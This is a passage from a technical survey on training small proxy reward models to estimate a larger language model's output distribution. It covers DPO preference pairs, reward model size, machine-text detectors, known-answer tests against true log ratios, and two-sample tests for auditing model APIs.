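Much of the experimental work on choosing pairs uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model. In place of a reward model's score, it uses a multiple of the log ratio of the trained model's probability to a fixed reference model's. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that for independent pairs, at the optimum, this quantity equals the log ratio of the preferred distribution to the rejected one, up to a constant.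 DPO therefore has the same ideal score as a proxy trained on the same pairs. But DPO experiments usually measure how good the trained model is, and provide little evidence about whether the ratio is accurate.

Pan and colleagues also point out that two sources of rejected text may produce similar results if they differ only where preferred text is rare. This is less reassuring for a proxy, because a student's early responses may fall where the larger model's text is rare, and reward models trained on the two sources would score those responses differently.

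The comparison text that gives the lowest training loss doesn't necessarily give the best model. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses per prompt from each of four models, scored them with an existing reward model, and ran DPO on pairs from 21 combinations of score levels. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest gave the lowest loss of the six combinations whose loss they recorded, but it didn't give the best models. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, preferred responses two standard deviations above the mean score and rejected responses two below gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2% on the instruction-following benchmark AlpacaEval 2, about three points better than the usual highest-against-lowest method. When the pairs were too close, with the rejected response one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was only 34.6%.

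### Pairs from two models of different size

The easiest way to make preference pairs is to have a larger and a smaller model answer the same prompts and always prefer the larger model's answer. This is also the simplest set-up for a proxy, so a recent disagreement about it matters here.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that the difference in size between two models is enough to give a usable preference signal, even if both models are weak. They took the 271,000 prompts behind Tülu 3, an openly documented model, and had Qwen 2.5 3B write every preferred response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one. DPO on these pairs raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data gave 63.0, although much larger models had written many of its responses and GPT-4o had judged them. GPT-4o preferred the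 3B model's response in 80.5% of the new pairs.

Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The benefit grew with the difference in quality up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. However, preferring the 72-billion-parameter model over the 32- or 14-billion one made the trained model worse than it was before training.

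One of their controlled experiments shows how much this kind of training can amplify a surface feature. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response before training and 81.1 after DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two. When both responses in each pair had three headings, the average rose only to 6.1.

Curci and colleagues tested single pairs on a wider range of models and got poorer results. They started with an existing preference dataset, in which a language model had judged responses from many models. They kept its prompts and replaced the responses with those of one larger and one smaller model, using five pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. They also tried drawing responses from seven or nine generators without a judge. The table gives the change in average score over seven benchmarks,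 in percentage points.

| Trained model | One pair (average of five) | Seven generators, no judge | Nine generators, no judge | Original data, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The single pairs looked better during training, with pairwise accuracy about 27% higher than with the original data and larger gaps between preferred and rejected responses. Curci and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were learning to recognise the generators.

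Length explains some of the poor results. Qwen3-4B wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3-0.6B, and Gemma 2 27B did so in 87% of its pairs with the 9B version. In the original data, the preferred response was longer only 55% of the time. But the OLMo 2 pairs also gave poor results, with almost no difference in length. For one pair of OLMo 2 models, a simple classifier used 11 formatting features, such as bold text and boxed answers, to separate the two models' answers to school mathematics problems. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random preferred response above a random rejected one, was 83%, and for another pair of models it was 100%.

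Shortcuts are therefore a likely but unproven cause of the poor results, since Curci and colleagues didn't remove the features and retrain. The partial recovery with more generators supports this explanation indirectly, but it didn't occur for Mistral.

The two papers conflict on whether a single pair of models can match a judged dataset. Differences in set-up may explain part of the conflict. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu and OLMo checkpoints of 7 and 8 billion parameters that had not yet gone through preference training. Curci and colleagues mostly trained finished chat models, though OLMo2-1B-SFT, an early checkpoint, also did badly in their study (−0.14 points against +4.80 with the original data, on four benchmarks). They didn't test the Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B pair that worked best for Geng's team. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which probably made each generator's output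 more consistent.

The papers' findings about such pairs are compatible, because a larger model's responses can be better on average and also easy to recognise by their formatting. Length or formatting alone may therefore account for most of a proxy's accuracy on pairs from two fixed models.

Adding generators helps a proxy less than it helps ordinary preference training. In the nine-generator data, three mid-ranking models wrote the preferred response in some pairs and the rejected response in others, so their habits appeared in both preferred and rejected responses. In a proxy's training data, the larger model always writes the preferred response, so adding generators changes only how often a habit appears in the rejected responses. If the larger model uses headings in 60% of its responses and the comparison model in 10%, headings alone identify the larger model's response with 75% accuracy.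 Adding an equal amount of text from a model that uses headings in 90% of its responses lowers this to 55%. If no available generator uses headings often, adding generators does not remove this cue.

### A procedure for building the pairs

The first step is to give every generator the same prompts, instructions and length limit as the larger model. Curci and colleagues discarded responses that hit the limit, because a response that stops mid-sentence can reveal its source.

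The next step is to select comparison text that matches the larger model's responses in length and format within each kind of prompt. Selecting among the larger model's responses instead would change t, the distribution that the proxy is supposed to represent. The log ratio of a response is the log ratio of its length plus the log ratio of its text given that length, so matching lengths removes the first term from the score. A builder who wants the full ratio can estimate that term from the two sets of lengths before matching and add it back. To check the matching, the builder can train a simple classifier on length and a dozen formatting features. If the classifier still separates the sources well, the reward model can use the same cues.

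It is better to use several generators, preferably from different families, and to record which one wrote each response. Adding log q back to the score requires all of the generators to be open, because q is the average of the probabilities they assign to a response, weighted by each generator's share of the data.

Researchers can keep one generator out of training and test the reward model on pairs that include that generator's responses. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the reward model has learned patterns specific to the generators it was trained on. This result isn't conclusive, because a reward model that is perfect for one source can be wrong about another. Training a second reward model with the held-out generator included shows how much accuracy was possible.

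Finally, the dataset should include near misses, which are responses close to what the larger model would write. They could come from a smaller model trained on the larger one's responses, from earlier versions of a student, or from the larger model's responses with a few sentences rewritten by another model. The best evidence for including them is the jump from 0.8 to 7.7 points in Fan and colleagues' experiment. Other results are less clear. Pukdee and colleagues' theory supports using nearly correct solutions for mathematics, but in their test on school problems, accuracy rose when they reduced the share of middle-scoring responses. Xiao's results also suggest that near misses shouldn't make up the whole dataset.

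Pairing a response with its own rewrite makes the two dependent, so the log-ratio theorem no longer applies. Pairing the rewrite with a separately sampled response to the same prompt avoids this.

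## How small the reward model can be

The log-ratio theorem describes a reward model whose score can be any function of the response, but some differences between responses have no effect on a small reward model's score. For example, a model with a few hundred million parameters can probably recognise a formal tone, but it may give the same score to a valid proof and a subtly broken one. With a small change, the theorem covers this case and explains how a reward model can miss something important and still have high pairwise accuracy.

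### What a weak reward model learns

Suppose a reward model can detect certain features of a response and gives the same score to all responses that share them. Write T(z) for the total probability that the larger model gives to responses with the combination of features z, and Q(z) for their total probability under the comparison text. Grouping responses in this way turns the average preference loss for a prompt into

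loss = sum over all a and b of T(a) Q(b) × softplus(s(b) − s(a))

where a and b are now combinations of features instead of individual responses. The expression has the same form as before, so the proof that Ma and colleagues give for an unrestricted score still works, and the ideal score becomes

score(x, y) = log [ T(z) / Q(z) ] + c(x)

The weak reward model therefore learns the density ratio of the features it can detect. This ratio, T(z)/Q(z), is the mean of t/q over the comparison source's responses with features z.

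Suppose responses differ only in whether they are formal and whether they are correct. The larger model's responses are formal 90% of the time and correct 80% of the time. The comparison text is formal 30% of the time and correct 50%. Within each source, the two features are independent.

| Response | Larger model | Comparison text | Ratio | Ideal score | Score from style alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
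| Formal, correct | 0.72 | 0.15 | 4.8 | 1.57 | 1.10 |
| Formal, wrong | 0.18 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.18 | 1.10 |
| Informal, correct | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.23 | −1.48 | −1.95 |
| Informal, wrong | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.06 | −2.86 | −1.95 |

A reward model that detects only style gives both kinds of formal response a score of log 3, because 3 is the average of 4.8 and 1.2. The next table shows its accuracy on held-out pairs, counting ties as half right.

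| What the reward model detects | Pairwise accuracy | Preference loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 50% | 0.693 | 0.380 |
| Correctness only | 65% | 0.597 | 0.284 |
| Style only | 80% | 0.358 | 0.045 |
| Both | 85% | 0.313 | 0 |

A perfect reward model is only about five points more accurate than one that judges style alone and can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The difference is small because in 66% of pairs, one response is formal and the other is not. Both reward models choose the formal response in these pairs, and they are right about 95% of the time. Correctness affects the choice only in the other 34%, where the styles match. The style-only model is right on 50% of those pairs and the perfect one on 65%. A 15-point difference on 34% of pairs is about 5 points overall.

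The loss is not much more informative for someone working with a closed model, because they don't have the floor of 0.313 to compare it with. A student trained on this reward model's score would get the same reward for a formal wrong answer as for a formal right one, but the loss of 0.358 looks good without that comparison.

Real reward models often detect a feature unreliably instead of missing it altogether. Suppose a reward model judges correctness accurately 60% of the time for responses from either source. It then labels 56% of the larger model's responses and 50% of the comparison text as correct. The ideal score gap between a response it labels correct and one it labels wrong is log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24, compared with 1.39 for a reward model that is always right. Correctness therefore still affects the score, but much less than it should.

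A reward model can also detect every feature it needs but fail to combine them. In the earlier example, two models use bullet points at opposite rates in mathematics and coding answers. A reward model that adds the same amount to the score for bullet points in both subjects has an accuracy of 50% on these sources, while one that can vary the amount by subject reaches 80%.

Features are rarely independent. If formal responses are also more often correct, a reward model that can't detect correctness will partly reward formality instead. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this problem for Bradley-Terry models trained on preferences. When many of the better responses in a dataset are detailed or polite, the reward model may give those features more weight even on prompts where they don't matter. Testing on held-out pairs from the same sources won't reveal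 the error, because those pairs contain the same correlation.

### One small reward model for students of every size

Published reward models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters. The survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that larger ones usually generalise better. But smaller ones have often been good enough for training.

The best-known case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters to train students with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower preference loss on held-out pairs, but their training was less stable. This made them a poor starting point for the value function, a second network that predicts rewards during reinforcement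 learning. A reward model and value function of that size would also have required much more compute. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably at a wide range of learning rates and produced equally strong students. Using the same reward model throughout also made it easier to compare students of different sizes.

This shows that a reward model with about one twenty-ninth as many parameters as the student can still train it well. It is weaker evidence about proxies, because the reward model only had to learn the preferences of the people who ranked responses. The lower validation loss at 175 billion parameters suggests that the smaller reward model missed something in the labels. That didn't seem to matter for the students, but in a proxy it would be an error in the estimated ratio. Similarly, Ye and colleagues found no improvement in their students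 with a larger discriminator, but they didn't test whether it estimated the ratio more accurately.

### Detectors and generators of different sizes

Detecting machine-written text is closer to a proxy's task, because the labels record where each text came from. In 2019 two groups tested detectors against generators of several sizes.

Zellers and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built Grover, a family of models that write news articles. They trained detectors on 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 human-written ones. The table gives the percentage of single articles that each detector classified correctly. BERT reads text in both directions at once, whereas Grover and GPT-2 read from left to right.

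| Detector | Approximate parameters | 1.5B generator | 355M generator | 124M generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | 1.5B | 91.6 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Grover-Large | 355M | 79.5 | 91.0 | 98.7 |
| BERT-Large | 340M | 68.0 | 78.9 | 93.7 |
| GPT-2 | 355M | 70.1 | 77.2 | 88.0 |
| Grover-Base | 124M | 71.3 | 79.4 | 90.0 |
| BERT-Base | 110M | 67.2 | 75.0 | 82.0 |
| GPT-2 | 124M | 67.7 | 73.2 | 81.8 |
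| fastText | 11M | 63.8 | 65.4 | 70.0 |

Every detector does worse against larger generators. Grover-Large's accuracy, for instance, falls from 98.7% to 79.5%. A better generator's text is more like human writing, which lowers the best accuracy any detector could reach, so the drop doesn't prove that Grover-Large is too small.

Comparing detectors on the same generator is more informative because the two sources stay nearly the same. The sampling setting can still vary, since Zellers and colleagues reported each combination of generator and detector at the setting that made detection hardest. On the largest generator's articles, the Grover detectors' accuracy rises from 71.3% at 124 million parameters to 91.6% at 1.5 billion, so the smallest one misses many differences that a larger one can find. Accuracy was higher when the detector had to pick the machine-written article from a pair with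 the same headline and other details. Against the 355-million-parameter generator, it rose from 65.4% to 73.0% for fastText and from 79.4% to 88.5% for Grover-Base.

Size doesn't fully explain a detector's accuracy, since Grover-Large does about ten points better than GPT-2 and BERT-Large on the largest generator's articles with roughly the same number of parameters. Zellers and colleagues attribute this to Grover's use of top-p sampling, which allows only the most probable tokens at each step, up to a total probability of p. Grover's tokens always come from this set. By their formula, pⁿ for a text of n tokens, a human text of 200 tokens would stay within the set only about 0.03% of the time at p = 0.96. A detector can use this difference only if its estimates of which tokens are probable are similar to the generator's.

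A small reward model from the larger model's own family may therefore detect things that other reward models of its size can't, but such a model is often unavailable when the larger model is closed.

OpenAI ran similar tests on GPT-2 for *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). A simple classifier based on words and two-word sequences recognised the output of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with 88% accuracy and that of the 1.5-billion-parameter version with 74%. When GPT-2 chose only from its 40 most likely tokens at each step, accuracy rose to 97% and 93%. Changing this one sampling setting raised accuracy on the largest generator by 19 points, so anyone comparing reward models of different sizes should keep it fixed.

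OpenAI also tried classifying text by the total probability that the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 gave it, without training a classifier. This reached only 83% to 85% accuracy on text from the 40-token setting, which was worse than counting words. By the log-ratio theorem, separating two sources requires the ratio of their probabilities, and this method used only one of the two, which may explain the lower accuracy.

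OpenAI's detector based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, had at most 356 million parameters and identified text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. RoBERTa consistently beat GPT-2 detectors of equal size, which partly contradicts the Grover results, where the left-to-right Grover models did best, so neither design is always better for a small reward model. OpenAI also found that detectors trained on a small generator's text did worse on a larger generator's text, whatever the detector's size, so adding parameters doesn't make up for training on the wrong source.

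Some later detectors don't use a trained classifier. DetectGPT (2023) makes small changes to a passage and checks whether they lower its probability under a language model. Binoculars (2024) compares the predictions of two related open models. Both methods depend on a language model's probabilities, so they don't show how small a trained reward model can be.

The 2019 results show that small classifiers can often separate one model's text from human text but miss more as the generator improves. The exact percentages are unlikely to hold for today's much stronger models. A detector that relied on the absence of unlikely tokens would also have the same weakness as the heading detector, because it couldn't rank two Grover articles.

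### Small reward models on preference benchmarks

More recent studies of size mostly use the 2,985 response pairs of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

Sarah Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, trained reward models of 150 and 400 million parameters from ModernBERT, a recent BERT-type model. She trained separate models for chat, reasoning and safety, along with one 400-million-parameter model for all three. The table compares their accuracy with that of a reward model 175 times larger.

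| Reward model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M, one per subject | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| 400M, one for all subjects | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| 400M, one per subject | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The 400-million-parameter reasoning model slightly outperforms the 70-billion-parameter one, but Pan acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like. Her models read both responses together and predict which is better, while the official RewardBench evaluation shows a reward model one response at a time.

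The format also makes these models unsuitable as proxies, because they don't score responses individually. Pan tried a classification layer on the model's internal state, which is closer to the standard reward model, but it did worse.

The 150-million-parameter specialists scored 2.8 points higher overall than the 400-million-parameter model that covered all subjects. A proxy for a narrow range of prompts may therefore need fewer parameters than a general one. However, Pan couldn't produce a good general model by averaging the specialists' weights.

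Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, compared 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters as starting points for reward models. They trained each on the same underlying responses, both with the preference loss and with regression, in which the reward model learns to predict ratings for attributes such as correctness and coherence. The table gives the results for the Qwen2.5 family.

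| Qwen2.5 size | Chat, regression | Chat Hard, regression | Overall, regression | Overall, preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 89.9 | 45.6 | 59.0 | 61.6 |
| 1.5B | 92.7 | 56.4 | 78.6 | 66.6 |
| 3B | 92.7 | 63.4 | 80.8 | 70.5 |
| 7B | 94.7 | 72.8 | 86.5 | 76.1 |

Accuracy on the ordinary chat pairs is about the same at every size, but on the harder chat pairs it rises by 7 to 11 points with each increase in size. Testing only the ordinary pairs would therefore suggest that 1.5 billion parameters are enough. The smallest model scores below 50% on the harder pairs, so it may be relying on cues that point to the wrong response.

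With the preference loss, model family can matter more than size. Falcon3-10B scored 57.7% and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 scored 54.5%, both below the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. With regression, the same two models reached 85.9% and 78.9%, so they weren't too small for the task. Ahrabian and colleagues saw much more overfitting and instability with the preference loss, which proxies normally use, so one poor run is weak evidence that a reward model of that size is too small.

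The starting checkpoint matters too. With regression, the original Llama-3.1-8B reached 72.9%, while the version after Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning reached 84.2%. This 11.3-point gain is larger than the gain from increasing model size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters within the Qwen2.5 family. Later stages of Tülu 3's training lowered the score to 80.2%.

Both studies measure agreement with judgements of quality, so a reward model could score well on RewardBench without having learned anything about how a particular larger model writes.

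### How to choose a size

None of these experiments compares scores with the probabilities of a specific larger model, so they can't provide a minimum size for a proxy. The builder has to find that size for the two sources in question.

A reasonable approach is to train reward models of at least four sizes from one family, such as the four Qwen2.5 models above, on the same pairs. The models should all start from the same stage of training, and each size needs its own learning rate search, as in Ahrabian's study. Training each size with several random seeds shows how much the results vary between runs.

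The builder can then plot held-out preference loss against reward model size. If the curve flattens, the smallest size on the flat part is a candidate. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) includes a similar plot for reward models that judge summaries, but with accuracy instead of loss.

The plot needs separate curves for easy and hard pairs. Hard pairs include near misses and pairs whose responses match in length and format. A pair can be counted as hard if the simple formatting classifier from the previous section gives its two responses nearly the same score. This is better than choosing the pairs that the smallest reward model gets wrong, which guarantees that that model will do badly on them. Some hard pairs should also have short responses, since OpenAI's RoBERTa detector passed 90% accuracy only at around 100 tokens.

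The style-and-correctness example shows why the hard pairs matter. Suppose the three smallest reward models detect only style, while the largest also detects correctness:

| Reward model | Loss on all pairs | Loss on pairs with matching style | Accuracy on pairs with matching style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three smallest | 0.358 | 0.693 | 50% |
| Largest | 0.313 | 0.597 | 65% |

A builder who stopped at the third size would see a flat curve at 0.358 and might choose the smallest model. On the matched pairs, the first three models have the ambiguous loss of 0.693, and only the fourth has a lower loss, which shows there was something to learn. It is therefore worth training one reward model much larger than the builder expects to use, even if running it on the full dataset would take too much compute.

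A flat curve can also mean that there are too few training pairs. Zellers and colleagues' detection accuracy on Grover-Mega's articles levelled off at about 92% with 5,000 machine-written examples, but rose as high as 98% with more. To check for this, the builder can retrain models of two or three of the sizes on half the pairs. If their losses rise noticeably, more data would probably lower the whole curve, and the larger models may benefit most. Repeating the same data is a poor substitute, as InstructGPT's reward model quickly overfitted when it went through its training set more than once.

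If the curve flattens early for some kinds of prompt and keeps falling for others, Pan's results suggest trying a separate small reward model for each kind before moving to a larger one. Scores from separate models aren't comparable, but scores for different prompts usually aren't comparable even when they come from the same model.

The plot can rule out sizes that are too small, but it is less useful for choosing between reward models with similar losses. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared several reward models of 44 million parameters. Small differences in their validation loss did not predict which ones would lead to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. The model with the highest loss avoided this problem, while others with lower losses did not.

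## Testing the score against the larger model's actual probabilities

A known-answer test can show whether the scores follow the larger model's probabilities, which a plot of loss against size can't. If the real target is closed, an open-weight larger model can stand in for it. The reward model trains on samples alone, as it would for the real target, and the builder then compares its scores with the true log ratios.

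### Running the known-answer test

The test needs two open models, a larger one (t) and a small generator (q) that supplies the comparison text. The 72- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 would work, and because they share a tokenizer, their probabilities refer to the same tokens. Both should sample from the full vocabulary so that the log-ratio theorem applies.

After training the reward model on one set of prompts, the builder samples perhaps 50 responses from each model for every prompt in a separate set, then runs every response through both models. Each run gives the log-probability of every token given the tokens before it, at the sampling temperature. These sum to log t or log q, depending on the model. The sum should include the token that ends the response, since stopping at that point also has a probability. Subtracting log q from log t gives the ideal score, up to the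 constant for each prompt.

The true ratios also determine the highest accuracy any reward model could reach. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (Kulynych and Asoodeh, 2026) builds on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that no scoring rule can beat the likelihood ratio at trading correct detections against false alarms. For a single prompt, pairwise accuracy is the area under the curve that plots this trade-off, so ranking the held-out pairs by their true ratios gives the maximum. The paper's algorithm traces the curve from comparison samples alone, weighting each by its ratio. Its error bound grows with the largest possible ratio, which is enormous for long responses, so sampling from both models is safer here.

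A stand-in is useful only if it differs from the comparison source about as much as the real target does. If the reward model reaches 95% accuracy on the real pair of sources but only 75% on the stand-in pair, the stand-in's gaps are narrower and easier to estimate, so a good result on the stand-in would be weak evidence about the real target.

### What to report

The most important measure is the rank correlation between the scores and the true log ratios, computed separately for each prompt and then averaged. Pooling responses to different prompts mixes in the constants c(x), which can lower the correlation for a good reward model or raise it for a bad one. With 50 responses to a prompt, the correlation has a standard error of about 0.14 when the true value is zero, but averaging over 400 prompts reduces this to about 0.007.

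The correlation should be computed separately on the larger model's responses, on the comparison text, and on both together. *NAE, Statistically* (2026) does something similar outside language, plotting learned log-likelihood ratios against the true ones for two toy distributions, first for all the test samples and then for each source.

To see whether the scores have the right spread, the builder can subtract each prompt's average from both the score and the true log ratio, then fit a line that predicts the log ratio from the score. The slope should be 1. A slope of 2 means that the gaps between scores are about half as wide as they should be. The builder can correct this error, but only if the ranking is right. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) shows that the density ratio can be recovered from any score that rises strictly with it. The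 builder divides the frequency of a given score among one source's samples by its frequency among the other's. With text, the builder has to do this separately for each prompt.

To measure the remaining error, Ma and colleagues take the difference between the score and the ideal score, subtract the average difference for each prompt, and average the squares over the student's responses. If the square root of that average is 2, the estimated ratios are typically wrong by a factor of about seven. Excess loss, the part of the preference loss above the floor, is also worth reporting, since the floor can be computed from the true ratios.

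The builder should split all of these figures by length, topic and rarity. Log ratios add up over tokens, so a reward model that only counts words can reach a fairly high correlation, but that correlation should vanish among responses of nearly equal length. For rarity, the builder can sort the larger model's responses by log t per token and look at the least likely fifth. Correlations tend to be lower within any narrow band, even for a good reward model, so the size of the error is a fairer way to compare bands.

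Builders who plan to add log q to the score should also compare the sum with log t. A high correlation is weak evidence that the reward model helps, because log q alone may correlate strongly with log t. Both models give low total log probabilities to long responses and high ones to common phrases. The comparison should therefore measure how much the sum improves on the correlation from log q alone.

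### A case with high accuracy and no correlation

Suppose a prompt has six possible responses, four with headings (A to D) and two without (E and F).

| Response | Larger model | Comparison text | True log ratio | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.01 | 3.69 | 2.2 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 | 2.71 | 2.6 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.03 | 1.61 | 2.0 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 2.4 |
| E | 0.04 | 0.45 | −2.42 | −2.4 |
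| F | 0.01 | 0.45 | −3.81 | −3.8 |

The reward model has a pairwise accuracy of 93.4%, counting ties as half right, and the highest possible accuracy is 95.7%. Its preference loss is 0.123, and the lowest possible loss is 0.100. But among the four responses with headings, which make up 95% of what the larger model writes, the rank correlation between score and true log ratio is exactly zero. Ranking those four in the reverse of their true order would still give an accuracy of 90.7%.

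Including E and F hides the problem. Over all six responses, the rank correlation is 0.71 and the slope is 0.99, but the slope over the first four is 0.26. If someone estimates probabilities by adding log q to the score, D looks like the most likely of the four and A the least likely, although the larger model writes A four times as often as D.

### The closest published results

No published study appears to have run this test with a small reward model and a much larger language model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examines the scores that reward models give to single tokens. It lists the most probable tokens under Google's Gemma models but leaves a full comparison with reward scores to future research.

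*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this test. They took 4,800 responses, two for each of 2,400 prompts, and computed each response's log-probability per byte under ten open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They then subtracted the median of the other nine models' values from each model's value, which gives a rough log ratio between that model and the others. Finally, they correlated these ratios with the scores of five ordinary reward models.

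The average absolute correlation was 0.08 to 0.12, depending on the reward model, although each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with individual language models. Weak correlations are unsurprising because these reward models were trained on preferences, not to recognise a particular model. The calculation also pools all the prompts, so differences between prompts could raise or lower the result. Still, the study shows that the measurement is practical on thousands of responses. Anyone building a proxy would have to repeat the measurement with a reward model trained for that purpose and with many responses per prompt.

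### When the larger model returns only text

Without the larger model's probabilities, a builder can still check whether the reward model's predicted probabilities are calibrated. In held-out pairs where the sigmoid of the score difference is 0.8, the larger model should have written the higher-scoring response 80% of the time. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) sorts pairs into ten bins by predicted probability and averages the gap between prediction and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of pairs. With 1,000 pairs in the 80% bin, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

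Researchers measured the calibration of a reward model for summaries. Its calibration error was 14.5% on English responses and 20.0% on the same responses translated into French, Spanish or German. They also replaced, inserted or deleted random words. A few changes reduced accuracy faster than confidence, but with many changes confidence fell too and calibration became very good. If a proxy behaves similarly, it will be most overconfident on text slightly unlike its training data, which is what a student is likely to write.

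A reward model can be well calibrated without having learned the full ratio. The style-only reward model from the previous section is perfectly calibrated over all pairs, because it has learned the correct ratio for the one feature it detects. Splitting the pairs by a feature it misses, such as correctness, exposes the error. When the two responses match in style but only one is correct, the reward model predicts 50%, while the larger model wrote the correct one 80% of the time. This check only works for features that the builder thinks of and can label.

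#### Estimating some probabilities by counting

For very short answers, sampling alone is enough to estimate a closed model's probabilities. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask models to choose from small sets of letters, numbers or colours, and record how often each answer appears. They use these counts to identify models, but a builder could collect them from the larger model and the comparison source as a small known-answer test of the score. For an answer with a probability of 0.1, the relative standard error is about 10% with 1,000 samples and 42% with 50. The test is fair only if the reward model's training data included short answers, and passing it would not show that the scores are right for essays.

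Counting takes many more requests for longer text. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) estimates the probability of each next token by sampling repeatedly from the same preceding text. In its attribution experiments, 1,000 samples did nearly as well as exact probabilities in most settings. If every token needs 1,000 samples, a 200-token response takes 200,000 requests. The service must also be able to continue a partly written response.

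#### Held-out generators, edits and changed prompts

The test on a held-out generator, which is part of the procedure for building the pairs, also needs no probabilities. At an accuracy of about 90%, 1,000 pairs from different prompts give a standard error of just under one percentage point.

Paraphrases show how much of the score depends on wording. A builder can make two edited versions of each response, one reworded by another model with the same answer, and one with a different answer but otherwise the same wording. Counting correct answers in samples gives a rough estimate of how much changing the answer should affect the score. Suppose the larger model answers a question correctly in 95 of 100 samples and the comparison source in 50 of 100. Based on the answer alone, a correct response should then score higher than an incorrect one by log 19, about 2.9. If changing the answer lowers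 the score by only 0.1 and rewording lowers it by 4, the reward model is mostly responding to wording. The builder needs to average over many responses because the true effect of changing the answer varies with the rest of the response.

Changing the prompt while keeping the responses tests whether the reward model uses the prompt. LeVine and colleagues found that accuracy fell less than they expected, even with completely random prompts. A proxy that is just as accurate with the wrong prompts is probably relying on the general style of the responses. However, the score of a mismatched response may not fall, because the response is unlikely under both models and the ratio of its probabilities can rise or fall.

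Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, changes the larger model's output distribution. Miao and colleagues found that even minor changes to the system prompt could make their test reject a match, although the model behind the service was the same. A builder should collect responses under the system prompts that matter for the intended use and report results for each.

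### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of text could have come from the same distribution. A builder can use one to see whether a service has changed its model since the training data were collected, or whether a student's responses still differ from the larger model's.

The reward model can itself serve as the test, but the builder has to train it first. With 1,000 fresh, independent pairs, an accuracy above about 52.6% is significantly better than chance at the 5% level. A reward model whose true accuracy is 55% would exceed that threshold about 94% of the time.

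*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents tests that need no training. The best one counts the positions at which two completions have the same token or character. If completions from the same source match more often than completions from different sources, the distributions differ. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that takes one response per prompt from a service and ranks it among many from a local copy of the model. The ranking is based on where the response's tokens fall in the local model's order of likelihood. If the models match, all ranks are equally likely. Miao's test compares the counts from its multiple-choice questions and combines the results into a single p-value.

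| Test | Text required | What it detected | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching positions | 10 completions per prompt from each source, 25 prompts | Compressed or watermarked versions of a model, with median power of 77.4% | Weaker within a model family |
| Rank within a local copy | One response per prompt from the service, many from the local copy | Compressed, fine-tuned and substituted models | Requires open weights |
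| Multiple-choice counts | 250 requests over five questions, plus stored reference counts | Most substitutions among 16 models | Covers only very short answers |

Gao's study also tested matching characters instead of tokens, which allows comparisons across tokenizers. This test still separated models from different families every time, but its power (the probability of detecting a difference that exists) fell to 75% for Llama-3.1 8B and 70B.

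*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much poorer results with the same kind of test. The test's power to detect compressed versions of smaller models stayed below 20%, and copies of the same model on different services could appear far apart. A significant result may therefore reflect the serving software, and failing to find a difference is weak evidence that two models are the same.

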